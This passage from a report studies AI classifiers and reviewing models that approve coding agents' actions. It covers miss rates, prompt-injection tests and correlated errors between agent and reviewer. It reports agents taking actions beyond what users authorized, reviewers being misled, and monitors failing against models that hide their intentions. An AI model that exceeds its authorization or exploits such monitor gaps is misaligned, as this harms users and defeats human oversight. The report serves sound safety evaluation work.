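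The second check removes most false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be from about 8% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action.

False alarms alone rarely trigger the return to manual approval. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent doing harmless work would need about 5,000 actions to collect 20 blocks. But the limit can come too late. If an agent attempts three dangerous actions and the classifier has a 17% chance of missing each one, independently, there is a 43% chance that at least one goes through before anyone is asked.

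There may be nobody to ask during an unattended run. Anthropic originally ended such runs when they reached the limit. According to its current documentation, *permission modes*, the blocked action doesn't run but the agent keeps working.

### Auto-review in Codex

Codex normally works inside a sandbox, which limits the files it can change and its access to the network. Auto-review applies only when the agent asks to do something outside those limits. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the feature changes who reviews these requests but gives the agent no extra permissions.

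| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What the model reviews | Most shell commands and other actions not on a safe list | Requests to go outside the sandbox |
| What it receives | User's messages and most proposed actions | User's messages, agent's visible updates, actions and their results |
| Reviewing model | Claude Sonnet 5 by default | GPT-5.4 Thinking, as of April 2026 |
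| Limit on refusals | 3 in a row or 20 in a session | 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews |
| What happens at the limit | The user gets prompts again | Codex stops its current turn |

Codex's reviewer has more context than Anthropic's, including the results that Anthropic removes, and can look up missing facts. This may help it understand an unusual request but also exposes it to more misleading material. A user can overrule a refusal for one retry, but the reviewer checks the retry too and can refuse again if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of refusal.

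Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review refused 90.3% of artificial test cases in which an agent went too far. They also found cases where it could be misled, and say it does not protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

### Evidence from real sessions and outside tests

Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers measured refusals of planted commands. To study real work, Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review. The sessions came only from accounts whose owners had agreed to the use of their data.

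A model then graded each session on two scales from 0 to 10. The first measured the severity of any harm, where 0 meant a reversible change on the user's own machine, 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database, and 10 meant irreversible harm to a whole company. The second measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm of severity 7 or more that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

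These are shares of flagged sessions only. If the pipeline flagged auto mode sessions more than 2.6 times as often as manual ones, auto mode would have the higher overall rate of serious harm. Anthropic doesn't report how often the pipeline flagged each kind.

Users also chose their own mode. Anyone who follows Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes changes by hand adds riskier work to the manual group. The comparison is therefore consistent with auto mode being safer, but it can't show how much of the difference auto mode caused.

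Apollo Research, an AI safety company, also tested the classifier by inserting artificial attacks into recordings of real coding work during a two-week trial. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it was protecting. Apollo tested it again, including on attacks that Anthropic had not had access to. Across both groups of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On the unseen attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Anthropic warns that the 7% doesn't apply to ordinary use, because Apollo designed the attacks to find failures.

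Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic also commissioned, tested prompt injection, in which the agent reads material containing hostile instructions. None of 720 attempts succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode, so nearly all of the protection came from the agents themselves. Auto-review made a larger difference to Codex, cutting the attack success rate from 19% to 5.8%. OpenAI has since released a new version, which may perform differently.

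Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), who work outside Anthropic, reported a less reassuring result in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They gave Claude Code 128 routine requests, such as cancelling old computing jobs, and deliberately left some of them vague. For each request, a fixed rule determined which jobs or files the user had authorized the agent to touch. The agent attempted 142 actions that went beyond that authorization, and auto mode let 115 of them (81%) through.

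In 51 of those 115 cases, the agent had edited a project file, which the classifier doesn't review. But the classifier still allowed 70% of the unsafe actions it did review, and it blocked 32% of the safe ones. Ji and colleagues stress that these rates aren't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because their test puts permitted and forbidden targets side by side. Anthropic has also changed the classifier since then. Still, a vague request resembles an unfamiliar goal in that the reviewer has to work out what the user wanted.

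### An agent that asks a language model when it is uncertain

Coding agents submit actions for approval because a rule requires it. *When to ASK* (Monteiro, Gavenski and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent that asks a language model for help when it is uncertain, which is closer to a flag.

The agent must cross a grid representing a frozen lake without falling into a hole. At each step, the system runs the agent's network 100 times with random parts switched off. If the resulting action probabilities vary a lot, or are spread over several actions, the system gives a language model a description of the surroundings and the agent's suggested move, then follows the model's choice.

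Asking did not consistently improve the agent's performance on maps of the size it had trained on. The team then took an agent trained on 8×8 maps and tested it on smaller ones. The table shows average reward, with 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for failing. The two language models have 32 billion and 72 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network.

| Map | Agent alone | With the 32-billion model | With the 72-billion model |
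|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 5×5 | 0.01 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| 6×6 | 0.00 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| 7×7 | 0.00 | 0.58 | 0.68 |

Models with 3 to 14 billion parameters barely helped, and none of the smaller models scored above 0.37. So a second model can substantially help an agent that doesn't know what to do, but only if the second model is capable enough.

On the smaller maps, the agent asked at every step, so the language model effectively took over. Using a model has a real advantage here, because a person could hardly answer that many questions for a whole fleet. But the test paired unfamiliar maps with a familiar goal. The prompt gave the goal's position and told the model to choose the safe move that brought the agent closest to it. With an unfamiliar goal, it may be impossible to write such clear instructions in advance.

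### When both models make the same mistake

A reviewing model helps most if it is right when the agent is wrong, but two models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors become more similar as models improve.

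Recent models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two answers. Each was right 91 to 93% of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means no relation and 1 means they always err together.

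If two judges each have an error rate e and their errors have correlation ρ, the chance that the second is wrong when the first is wrong is

e + ρ(1 − e)

With e = 0.08 and ρ = 0.56, the chance that the second judge is wrong when the first is wrong is about 60%. A second judge that is right 92% of the time overall would therefore catch only about 40% of the first one's mistakes.

Choosing a reviewer from another company may not help much. In the same study, errors were nearly as correlated between frontier models from different companies as between models from one company. Frontier models' errors were much less correlated with those of smaller open models (0.07), but the smaller models were right only about 66% of the time. By a similar calculation, a small model would catch about 55% of a frontier model's mistakes but also reject about a third of its correct answers, compared with about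 4% for the frontier reviewer.

A second model may not be an independent check, even if it is a different kind of model. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a cheaper "decision model" on grading tasks, and the language models repeated nearly all of the decision model's confident errors.

In the example fleet, the agents still flag 54 of the day's 60 unfamiliar goals and obey 90% of correct answers. The reviewing model answers all 54 flags in time.

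| Who answers | Harmful actions stopped, out of 60 |
|---|---|
| People who are right 90% of the time | 39 |
| A model that is right 90% of the time, with independent errors | 44 |
| A model that is wrong 60% of the time when the agent is | 19 |
| People who catch 13.6% of dangerous requests | 6 |

The 60% comes from comparing pairs of answers, so it is only a rough guide to approving actions. But it suggests that a reviewing model could be much worse than careful people and still much better than people who click through prompts.

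A reviewing model can sometimes block a harmful action without interpreting the goal correctly. Suppose an agent interprets "clear shelf 14" as an order to throw everything away. A reviewer that makes the same mistake might still block the action under a rule against destroying goods without explicit permission. This works only if the harm looks like something the rule covers. If the agent carefully moves the goods to the wrong customer's van, both models may treat this as ordinary work.

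Anthropic and OpenAI normally use one of their own models to check another. They try to make the reviewer more independent by giving it a narrower job, and Anthropic also gives it different information. This may reduce shared errors, but neither company reports how often its agent and reviewer misunderstand the same request.

Auto mode may also weaken deferral before the reviewer is involved. According to Anthropic's documentation, it "nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions", although the agent still asks when the user's instructions explicitly rely on it doing so. An agent that would have asked what "clear" meant may now proceed on its best guess, and the classifier would then judge its actions without anyone having answered the question.

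### The remaining 11%

Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer, objected on his blog that it would have let through the other 11%. He accepts that asking people to approve every few steps doesn't work and that auto mode is better, but he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims and prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

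Going back to manual approval wouldn't solve the problem Willison describes, because the testers caught hardly any of the commands that auto mode missed. But auto mode's 11% miss rate matters more if agents do more work. The testers missed about 86% of dangerous commands, nearly eight times as many as auto mode. If auto mode led people to run eight times as many commands, and the same share were dangerous, about as many dangerous ones would get through as before. Anthropic reports a much smaller rise in output so far, with business customers who use auto mode completing about 25% more code changes.

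In its documentation, Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes changes and auto mode "for tasks where you trust the general direction". When an agent flags an unfamiliar goal, the general direction is almost by definition in doubt, so by this advice the decision should go to a person.

Some of the engineers Vorwerck interviewed already divide their work this way. One at the software company Gusto checks every action by hand when Claude Code is working on live infrastructure. The engineer at Nuro reviews the comments it writes on colleagues' code before they go out, and a manager at Garner Health doesn't let it send messages to other people without approval. These rules depend on what an action could affect. An operator could add a rule for unfamiliar work, such as sending the first few jobs of any new kind to a person.

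### What is left for people

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate what remains with a typical sample of 10,000 Codex actions at OpenAI:

| | Actions |
|---|---|
| Run inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Approved by the reviewing model | 713 |
| Refused, after which the agent found a safer way | 4 |
| Refused, after which the agent asked the user | 3 |

Under manual approval, the user would have received 720 prompts instead of three. If the example fleet's 345 daily questions fell by the same proportion, its reviewers would get about three every two days. They could spend an hour on each. A larger share of the questions would probably concern real problems, which should help them stay alert.

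The questions that reach the reviewer would also be harder, because the model has already approved the easy ones and the agent has failed to find another way to do the job. The reviewer joins in the middle of work they haven't followed, and may have lost some skill because they no longer handle routine cases.

An operator might cut the review team to match, which would leave too few people for a burst like the one on the morning the warehouse changes its labels. Or the model might approve the same wrong action for all 200 agents within seconds, without the reviewers receiving any questions.

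The three questions in OpenAI's sample also come only from actions that the reviewing model refused. If the agent and the reviewing model both misunderstand a goal, the action is among the 713 approvals, and no person sees it. To find such mistakes, an operator also has to check some of the approvals.

Random checks would be slow to find mistakes that both models make. If one approval in 1,000 is such a mistake and a reviewer checks 20 a day, the reviewer will come across one about every 50 working days, and will still have to recognize it. Checking the approvals that a detector scores as most unfamiliar would probably find more of them, provided the detector doesn't miss the same cases.
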